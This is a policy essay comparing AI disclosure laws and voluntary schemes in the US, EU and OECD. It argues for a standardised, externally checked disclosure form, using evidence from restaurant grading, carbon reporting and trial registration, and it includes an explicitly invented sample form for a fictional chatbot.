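In 2023 the G7 countries began the Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code. Participants answer a common questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them.

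The Hiroshima questionnaire covers societal impact more directly than the American state laws do, with questions about research and investment to reduce socio-economic and environmental risks. But these questions are about a company's efforts, so a developer can answer by describing a training programme for workers without estimating how many jobs its models affect. Developers also answer in their own words, which makes their answers harder to compare even though the questions are the same.

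The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is also voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may have no common standard for their first month. None of these announced steps requires a company to publish information about its models' effects on society.

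The SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts are still bills in Congress, so they don't require anyone to disclose anything. The source list for the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026) identifies the FRONTIER Act as House bill 9925 of the current Congress. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce any bill not passed by then.

A federal law could also reduce what companies have to disclose if it overrode state laws and required less. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) discusses Senator Maria Cantwell's separate framework and argues that a federal law should override state laws because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. On the Hoover Institution's podcast, the economist Patrick McLaughlin compares this patchwork to the tolls on the medieval Rhine.

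The state laws already offer a partial solution to duplication. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following federal rules that are at least as strict. Illinois allows this for its whole law, provided that the federal rules also require equivalent independent audits. Congress could end much of the duplication by passing rules that meet these conditions, without overriding the state laws.

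### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who reports | What the public sees | What only officials see | Who checks | Effects on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Frontier developers; most duties only if large | Framework, reviewed yearly; report with each model; yearly incident totals from 2027 | Internal-use risks, usually quarterly; incidents within 15 days | Attorney general can sue; no required audit | Only through catastrophic risk |
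| New York, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but incident totals from 2028 | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | New state office and attorney general; no required audit | Only through catastrophic risk, unless the office adds rules |
| Illinois, from January 2027, some duties from 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus redacted yearly audit; incident totals from 2029 | As in New York | Independent auditor, state agency and attorney general | Only through catastrophic risk |
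| EU, all general-purpose models | Developers offering them in the EU, with some open-source exemptions | Summary of training content | Technical documentation on request, including training energy | AI Office, since August 2026 | Energy; measures against bias in data |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Their developers | Summaries of safety documents, if needed to reduce risk | Framework, model reports; incidents within 2 to 15 days | AI Office, since August 2026 | Manipulation, and other risks if systemic |
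| OECD framework for the Hiroshima process | Volunteers | Answers to the questionnaire | Nothing required | Nobody verifies the answers | Companies' efforts, not outcomes |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | No publication duty announced | Not specified in the announced steps | Outside auditors, due by December 31, 2026 | Not in the announced steps |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | No duty in force |

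### How far the laws reach beyond catastrophe

The three American laws mostly require disclosure about catastrophic risk, and they leave developers almost entirely free to decide whether to report effects on jobs, learning, dependence and the environment. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that companies study the impacts of their technologies internally and that public trust would benefit from more access to information. But no section of SB 53 requires a company to publish such a study unless it concerns catastrophic risk.

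The claim is too strong for the EU, where the AI Office can obtain energy figures and developers of the most powerful models must assess manipulation. A European regulator could also learn from an incident report that an individual was harmed. But if "disclosure" means telling the public, the claim is nearly right even in the EU, because the main document that every developer must publish is about training data.

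Existing duties to report effects on jobs fall on employers. New York's form for notifying the state of mass layoffs has included a question about automation since March 2025. The form covers only the layoffs an employer reports, but the payroll data suggest that the main effect so far is on young people whom firms never hired. None of the schemes in the table requires a developer to measure effects on employment or on what students learn.

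Dependence is partly an exception because of another California law, Senate Bill 243. Passed in 2025, it requires companies that run companion chatbots to publish how they respond to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state will post the data online. A rise in referrals could reflect better detection rather than more users in crisis, but outsiders will have a regular count of something that developers have so far published only when they chose to.

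The EU also requires data centres above a certain size to report their energy and water use, but only for whole sites, not particular models. The AI Office can ask how much energy was used to train a model, though nobody has to report how much the model uses in total after deployment.

Developers also have wide discretion over reporting harms that build up slowly. Suppose a company's own trial finds that its chatbot makes heavy users slightly lonelier. Under SB 53, the company can keep the result to itself. In the EU, it would have to consider whether the effect is a systemic risk. If it decided that it was, the finding would belong in its report to the AI Office, but the chatbot's users might still never hear about it.

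## The case for a standard disclosure, and the objections

Current law mostly lets developers decide what the public learns about a chatbot's everyday effects, such as dependence or lost jobs. Supporters of structured disclosure want every large developer to fill in the same form on the same dates.

### The argument in five steps

1. Developers hold evidence about their models' effects that other people need.
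2. They have little reason to publish the parts that hurt them.
3. What they do publish follows no common format, so readers can't compare companies or years.
4. A fixed form would let users, researchers and governments compare developers and act on what they learn.
5. Developers would then behave better, because they would expect people to react.

The evidence on the first three steps is fairly good. Only developers can count how many people discuss an election with their chatbots, audits have found large gaps in what developers publish, and even a single company's scores are hard to compare from year to year. The last two steps are predictions about a form that doesn't exist yet, so the evidence for them has to come from other fields.

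An old argument in economics suggests that no law should be needed to make developers disclose how often their products cause harm. Suppose that four chatbots seriously harm 1, 2, 3 and 4 users in every 100,000, and that customers who see no figures assume the average, 2.5. The two safest developers gain by publishing their figures. Customers then assume 3.5 for the other two, so the developer with a rate of 3 publishes as well, and customers can infer the last one's rate. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this argument in 1981. For it to work, customers must notice when a developer publishes no figures, and anyone must be able to check the published ones easily. Neither is currently true of chatbots. A standard form with outside checks would help with both, even if it were voluntary.

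### Restaurant grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card showing the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Restaurants had been inspected before, but diners had rarely seen the results. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card almost immediately and others required it months later, which let them compare restaurants under different rules at the same time.

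They reported three effects. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Restaurants with an A took in 5% more revenue than those with a B, although scores had made no difference to revenue before the cards. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Hygiene improved almost as much where display was voluntary, as Grossman and Milgrom's argument would predict, but owners there may have expected display to become compulsory soon.

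The result on illness became a favourite example for supporters of disclosure, and nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grading, but the result has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. They found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grade cards were introduced. Admissions then fell across the region as the outbreak faded, so Los Angeles seemed to improve faster than the state as a whole. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading, they found almost the same "effect".

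Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall was still pronounced compared with central and northern California. They acknowledged that it was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That could be part of the explanation, but the cards can't explain a decline in Los Angeles admissions that began in about 1994, before the cards were introduced.

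Without the result on illness, the rise in scores is harder to interpret. Inspectors may have become more lenient once a low grade could drive customers away, and Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data as evidence against this. The revenue result, which Ho and colleagues did not re-examine, is better supported. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a later study in San Francisco, also found that customers respond to hygiene scores. Posting the scores on the review site Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with the others, and a prominent alert cut them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were later less likely to get a second one.

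Restaurant grades are therefore good evidence that people use simple, independently checked information when they see it at the moment of choosing. The evidence that grades make food safer is much weaker.

### Carbon reports in Britain and France

Carbon reporting provides better evidence that companies change in response to disclosure. Since late 2013, Britain has required companies listed on major stock exchanges to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with 104 listed companies from other EU countries between 2009 and 2018. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins.

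The researchers used data from the EU's carbon trading register, which contains independently verified emissions for each industrial site, so emissions were measured the same way before and after the law. Anyone could already look up the figures for each site. The law made companies add them up and print the total where investors would see it. The findings suggest that the way information is presented can change conduct even when little of the information is new.

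The 8% figure is uncertain, however. All the companies under the new rule were British, so anything else that changed for British industry after 2013 could explain part of the fall. Downar and colleagues left out power stations to avoid one such change, a rise in the price Britain charged them for emissions. An earlier version of the paper put the reduction at 14% to 18%, so the estimate also depends on choices in the analysis.

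France had less success. It requires companies with more than 500 employees to file a carbon report every few years. Bourveau, Garel and Romec (2024), in *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure*, found that only 53% of 2,124 private companies filed even one between 2014 and 2021, and that companies in carbon-intensive industries were less likely to file. There was no fine at first, and the one introduced in 2015 was only €1,500. The researchers found no sign of active enforcement. Only about half of the companies that filed explained how they had calculated their direct emissions, and 2% mentioned an outside audit. The reports were posted on the website of a little-known agency.

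Britain's rule used verified figures in a common unit, in a document that investors already read. France had a template but no common method, and almost no penalty for ignoring it. AI developers could report their electricity use in the British way fairly soon. Their reports on emotional dependence would be more like the French ones, because developers have no agreed way to measure it.

### Naming the test in advance

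Registration of clinical trials can improve conduct even if few people read the register. Researchers who register a trial state in advance which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. Without that commitment, they can measure many outcomes and emphasise the best one. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to affect each of ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one apparent effect is

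1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had registered in advance and 17 (57%) found a benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials had registered, and only two (8%) found a benefit on theirs. Yet 12 of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome, which the researchers might have presented as the main result if they had not registered a different one in advance.

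Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care was also improving, which made it harder for a new treatment to do better. Results from other studies conflict. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable results in 89% of unregistered trials and 64% of registered ones, but only 35 of the trials were unregistered. For new cancer drugs, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials were just as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones. Registration probably does reduce selective reporting, but by less than the fall from 57% to 8% in Kaplan and Irvin's study suggests.

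AI developers can also choose which results to publish. A company can run 20 tests of a new model and publish only the five that show improvement. If it had to name its tests publicly before running them, readers would know which results were missing.

### What happened when a conference asked for impact statements

In 2020 the AI research conference NeurIPS tried a disclosure rule that required every paper to include a statement about its possible effects on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 statements. The median length was 138 words, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out, often by stating that the requirement was "not applicable". OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. Authors used words meaning "positive" more often than words meaning "negative", though the researchers call this a crude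 measure of what the statements discussed.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) cites a survey of 50 researchers in which authors described writing the statements as a burden and most spent less than two hours on it. They had little reason to spend longer, since the conference set no standard of quality and would not reject a paper for its statement alone.

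According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), ethics advisers separately reviewed 13 papers that reviewers had flagged. As a result, the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a question in a checklist. The current rules, reprinted in *FormCoach* (2025), let authors answer "yes", "no" or "NA" with a sentence or two of justification. The guidance in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) asks authors to consider harms that could arise when a technology works as intended, gives wrong results or is misused. But a paper can satisfy the rule without considering these harms. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics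 paper, answers "no" and explains that it briefly discussed positive impacts and did not address negative ones.

*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) describes a stronger requirement at Stanford, where researchers must complete an ethics review before they can receive certain funding.

NeurIPS asked authors to imagine the consequences of work that often had no users yet, whereas a chatbot's developer could answer disclosure questions from its records. The failure of the NeurIPS impact statements is therefore only partial evidence against structured disclosure, though it does show that people write very little when nothing depends on their answers.

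### Studies of AI documentation

The most relevant evidence comes from research on documentation for AI systems themselves. *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), a review for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, examined 37 proposed documentation methods and 21 empirical studies. Only eight of the proposals came with empirical evidence to guide or evaluate them. The review found little evidence directly linking documentation to better governance, and mixed support for the ways it is supposed to help.

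In one study of 23 practitioners, those who received documentation with a dataset were more likely to notice ethical problems without prompting. But people with and without it struggled to work out what to do about the problems. In other studies, practitioners copied text from documents about different systems or left questions blank. Fewer than 30% of public model cards included any evaluation results.

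Winecoff and Bogen attribute much of this to incentives. The people who write documentation often aren't the ones who benefit from it, and employers are more likely to promote staff for building products than for documenting them. Some practitioners also worry that a written record of possible harms could create legal trouble. Standard formats make systems easier to compare, but they can leave out a risk peculiar to one system. Simplifying the text doesn't always help. In one study, many non-technical readers of a model's documentation could not identify what the model was for.

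These studies suggest that a longer model card is unlikely to accomplish much. A short form with fields for numbers and for who checked them is more likely to be useful.

### A sample form

The contents of a form should depend on who will use it. In 2026 Partnership on AI published draft recommendations on what companies should tell investors and others about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. The draft was still open for comment in late September, when Allison-Hope and Wallace explained the thinking behind it. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope counts it as a client, so they are not neutral, but both have decades of experience with corporate sustainability reports.

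Allison-Hope and Wallace recommend publishing what is "material", meaning information whose omission could reasonably be expected to influence the main readers' decisions, such as financial risks for investors or effects on society for governments. They want standard topics, consistent methods and a predictable schedule, but doubt that a single report can serve everyone.

The form below is meant for regulators, researchers and organisations choosing a chatbot. It covers a six-month period for Marlow, an invented chatbot with 20 million weekly users. All the figures are invented.

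| Item | Entry | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Use by purpose | Writing 28%, practical advice 24%, information 22%, programming 9%, health 6%, companionship 3%, other 8%. Random sample of 500,000 conversations, sorted by software that agreed with human readers 91% of the time | A university team, using 2,000 conversations from consenting users |
| Bias test, named before the period began | 94% right on ambiguous questions (± 1.0 points) and 90% on questions that contain the answer (± 1.3). 2,000 questions of each kind, in English only | An outside laboratory repeated the test |
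| Users showing signs of suicidal planning | 0.18% a week (0.16% to 0.20%). Software flagged 0.20%; clinicians confirmed 72% of a sample of 1,000; the software catches about 80% of true cases (72% to 90%) | Clinicians chosen by the auditor |
| Serious incidents | 14, of which the developer found five and other people reported nine | The auditor compared the list with complaints; a regulator has the details |
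| Energy and water | 7,800 MWh for answering users and 2,600 MWh for training; 9 million litres of cooling water | The auditor, from meter readings |
| Data workers | 1,100, through two named contractors; lowest pay $4.10 an hour; 240 of them review violent or sexual material | Nobody outside the company |
| Effects on jobs and learning | Not measured | Nobody |

The rate of suicidal planning includes a correction for the detector's errors. The software flags 0.20% of users, but only 72% of those are true cases, and it catches only 80% of the true cases that exist. The estimate is

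0.20% × 0.72/0.80 = 0.18%

or 36,000 people a week. Clinicians can estimate the false alarms by reading a sample of flagged conversations. Finding out how many cases the software misses is harder, because someone has to look for them among the conversations it didn't flag, and this accounts for the range given in the form.

A row marked "not measured" is useful, though it may look wasted, because it discloses a skipped evaluation, and Reuel and colleagues never found a developer that admitted to skipping one. A journalist could ask why Marlow's developer has not studied learning when students use its chatbot every day. The word "nobody" beside the data workers' pay is also useful, because it shows that the figure is the company's own claim.

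### Trade secrets and attackers

Developers object that disclosure would help competitors. The sample form leaves out training data and model design, where this concern is most serious. The breakdown by purpose could show a rival which uses are growing, but OpenAI and Anthropic already publish similar figures about their own products. The training energy figure could help a competitor estimate how much computing a model needed. A developer could publish it a year late or round it, as long as the rounding doesn't hide differences that matter to readers. The objection justifies leaving out or delaying some items, but developers could still publish most of the form.

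Disclosure could also help people who want to misuse a model. If a report describes in detail how someone got around a safeguard, others can copy the method until the developer fixes the problem. Publishing only the number of incidents carries far less risk, and officials can receive the details in confidence. Knowing that a fraud detector misses 20% of cases gives a criminal little help, but a description of the missed cases would be valuable. A public form should therefore include error rates but no examples of how to cause the errors.

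### The cost to small developers

If staff time and outside checks for the form cost $150,000 a year, a company with sales of $2 million would spend 7.5% of its revenue on them, while one with sales of $20 billion would spend less than a thousandth of 1%. Requiring the same form from both would therefore favour the companies that already dominate the market.

To limit the cost to small companies, it would be better to require the full form only from developers with many users, and to ask the rest only for incidents and the tests most relevant to their product. The usual proposal is to exempt small companies, as the American state laws do for most of their duties, but a revenue threshold would miss a small company whose companion chatbot could do considerable harm to lonely teenagers. Developers of open-weight models often can't see how people use their models, so they should be able to write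 "unknown" without penalty. With these changes, cost is a weak objection to the form, though it remains a good reason to keep it short.

### Box-ticking

The NeurIPS statements and the copied documentation show that people can satisfy a disclosure rule without revealing much. A rule that requires numbers is harder to satisfy with standard phrases, especially if someone outside the company checks the numbers. But companies may then improve the figure instead of the product. Phillip Leslie raised this concern about his own field in a 2005 article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, warning that American health insurers with report cards might pursue the best grade even if the criteria were not ideal for them.

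Marlow's developer could try to make its figures look better by weakening its detector. If the software caught only 40% of true cases instead of 80%, it might flag 0.10% of users instead of 0.20%. On a form that listed only the number of flagged users, the problem would appear to have halved. The sample form would still give 0.10% × 0.72/0.40, or 0.18%, provided an outsider had measured how many cases the software missed.

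Other kinds of gaming are harder to prevent. Ho and colleagues cite research concluding that report cards on heart surgery made patients worse off overall because of how hospitals selected patients. A chatbot company could similarly lower its rate of suicidal conversations by turning away anyone who seems distressed, and some of those people might have nobody else to talk to. Officials should therefore be slow to attach rewards or penalties to a single harm rate. The objection about gaming is correct for disclosure forms that nobody checks, and partly correct even for good ones.

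### Readers who ignore disclosures

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure" (quoted in Ho and colleagues). They argue that people already face far more disclosures than they can read, and often don't understand the ones they do read. They are probably right about most chatbot users, who won't study a table of detector errors before asking a question.

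A letter grade in a restaurant window works because it is short and most diners want the same thing. A single grade for a chatbot would be much less useful, because a school and a software company care about different risks. But disclosure can work even if most users ignore it. A hospital's purchasing department could read the form before choosing a product for thousands of patients, and a consumer magazine could turn it into a simple comparison. Once companies in Britain had to publish a total, investors and journalists no longer had to look up every factory. The case for disclosure should rest on its value to these professional readers, since there is little evidence that a detailed form would change ordinary users' habits.

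### Fixing a standard too early

AI changes quickly, and a law that named particular benchmarks could require developers to report them long after they stopped being useful. A fixed list also directs attention to the harms people had thought of when they wrote it.

Waiting would also lose information, because nobody can go back and measure what users were like before chatbots became common. A standard could require some items permanently and treat others as provisional. Electricity use, the number of incidents and the wages of data workers will still be meaningful measures in ten years. Bias tests and measures of dependence will need to change, so a committee could review them every two years and, whenever it replaced one, require results from both the old and new versions for a time. The objection therefore gives good reason not to fix a list of benchmarks in law, but little reason to leave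 out lasting measures such as electricity use.

France's experience shows the risk of the opposite mistake, however. If the rules specify headings but no methods, the results will have the same titles but won't be comparable.

### Whether American law allows it

In the United States, a company can argue that mandatory disclosure violates its freedom of speech. X Corp., which runs the social network X, made this argument against a California law that required large platforms to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies state their views on politically controversial subjects. California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce them.

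Courts are more lenient when a law requires a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its own products. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, such a requirement generally needs only to be reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and not unduly burdensome. A requirement to report energy use in megawatt-hours should be fairly safe under this standard. A requirement to report how often a chatbot spreads "disinformation" would be much riskier, because the company would first have to decide which political claims are false.

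xAI has tested a law closer to structured disclosure. In December 2025 it sued to stop California from enforcing its requirement that developers publish a summary of their training data. It argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. That ruling was preliminary and did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

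A legislature could reduce the legal risk by asking for counts and test results rather than a company's opinions. It could also make the form a condition of selling to government agencies, which would leave companies free to decline the business, although courts limit such conditions too. The First Amendment seriously constrains how a form can be worded, but the cases so far don't rule one out.

### Researcher access, audits and confidential reports

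Some critics propose alternatives to a public form, such as giving independent researchers access to a developer's records. These researchers could answer questions that no standard form would include, such as whether people who ask a chatbot about symptoms later see a doctor. But only a few teams can have access at a time, and under voluntary schemes the developer chooses them. Their studies also end, whereas a form would continue to produce comparable figures every six months.

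Outside audits are better than disclosure at checking whether a company's claims are true. The French carbon reports, which almost nobody audited, show what can happen without them. But an audit can't replace disclosure, because the auditor needs a defined set of figures to check. If a company publishes only the auditor's approval, readers learn that its records are in order but not how many people its product harmed. Auditors also depend on the companies that pay them, so a regulator should choose the auditor or at least be able to reject one.

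Confidential reporting suits information that would help attackers or competitors. Officials can ask follow-up questions and compare several developers without publishing their secrets. But the public has to trust the officials to notice problems and act on them. Hospitals can't use the confidential reports to choose a chatbot, and outside researchers can't check them for errors.

These methods work better together. Suppose Marlow's next form shows that the rate of suicidal planning has doubled. The public would see the change in the published rate, an auditor could determine whether the detector or the users had changed, and researchers with access to the conversations could look for the cause. If they found that a particular kind of prompt led to dangerous replies, the developer could report the details confidentially to officials while it fixed the model.
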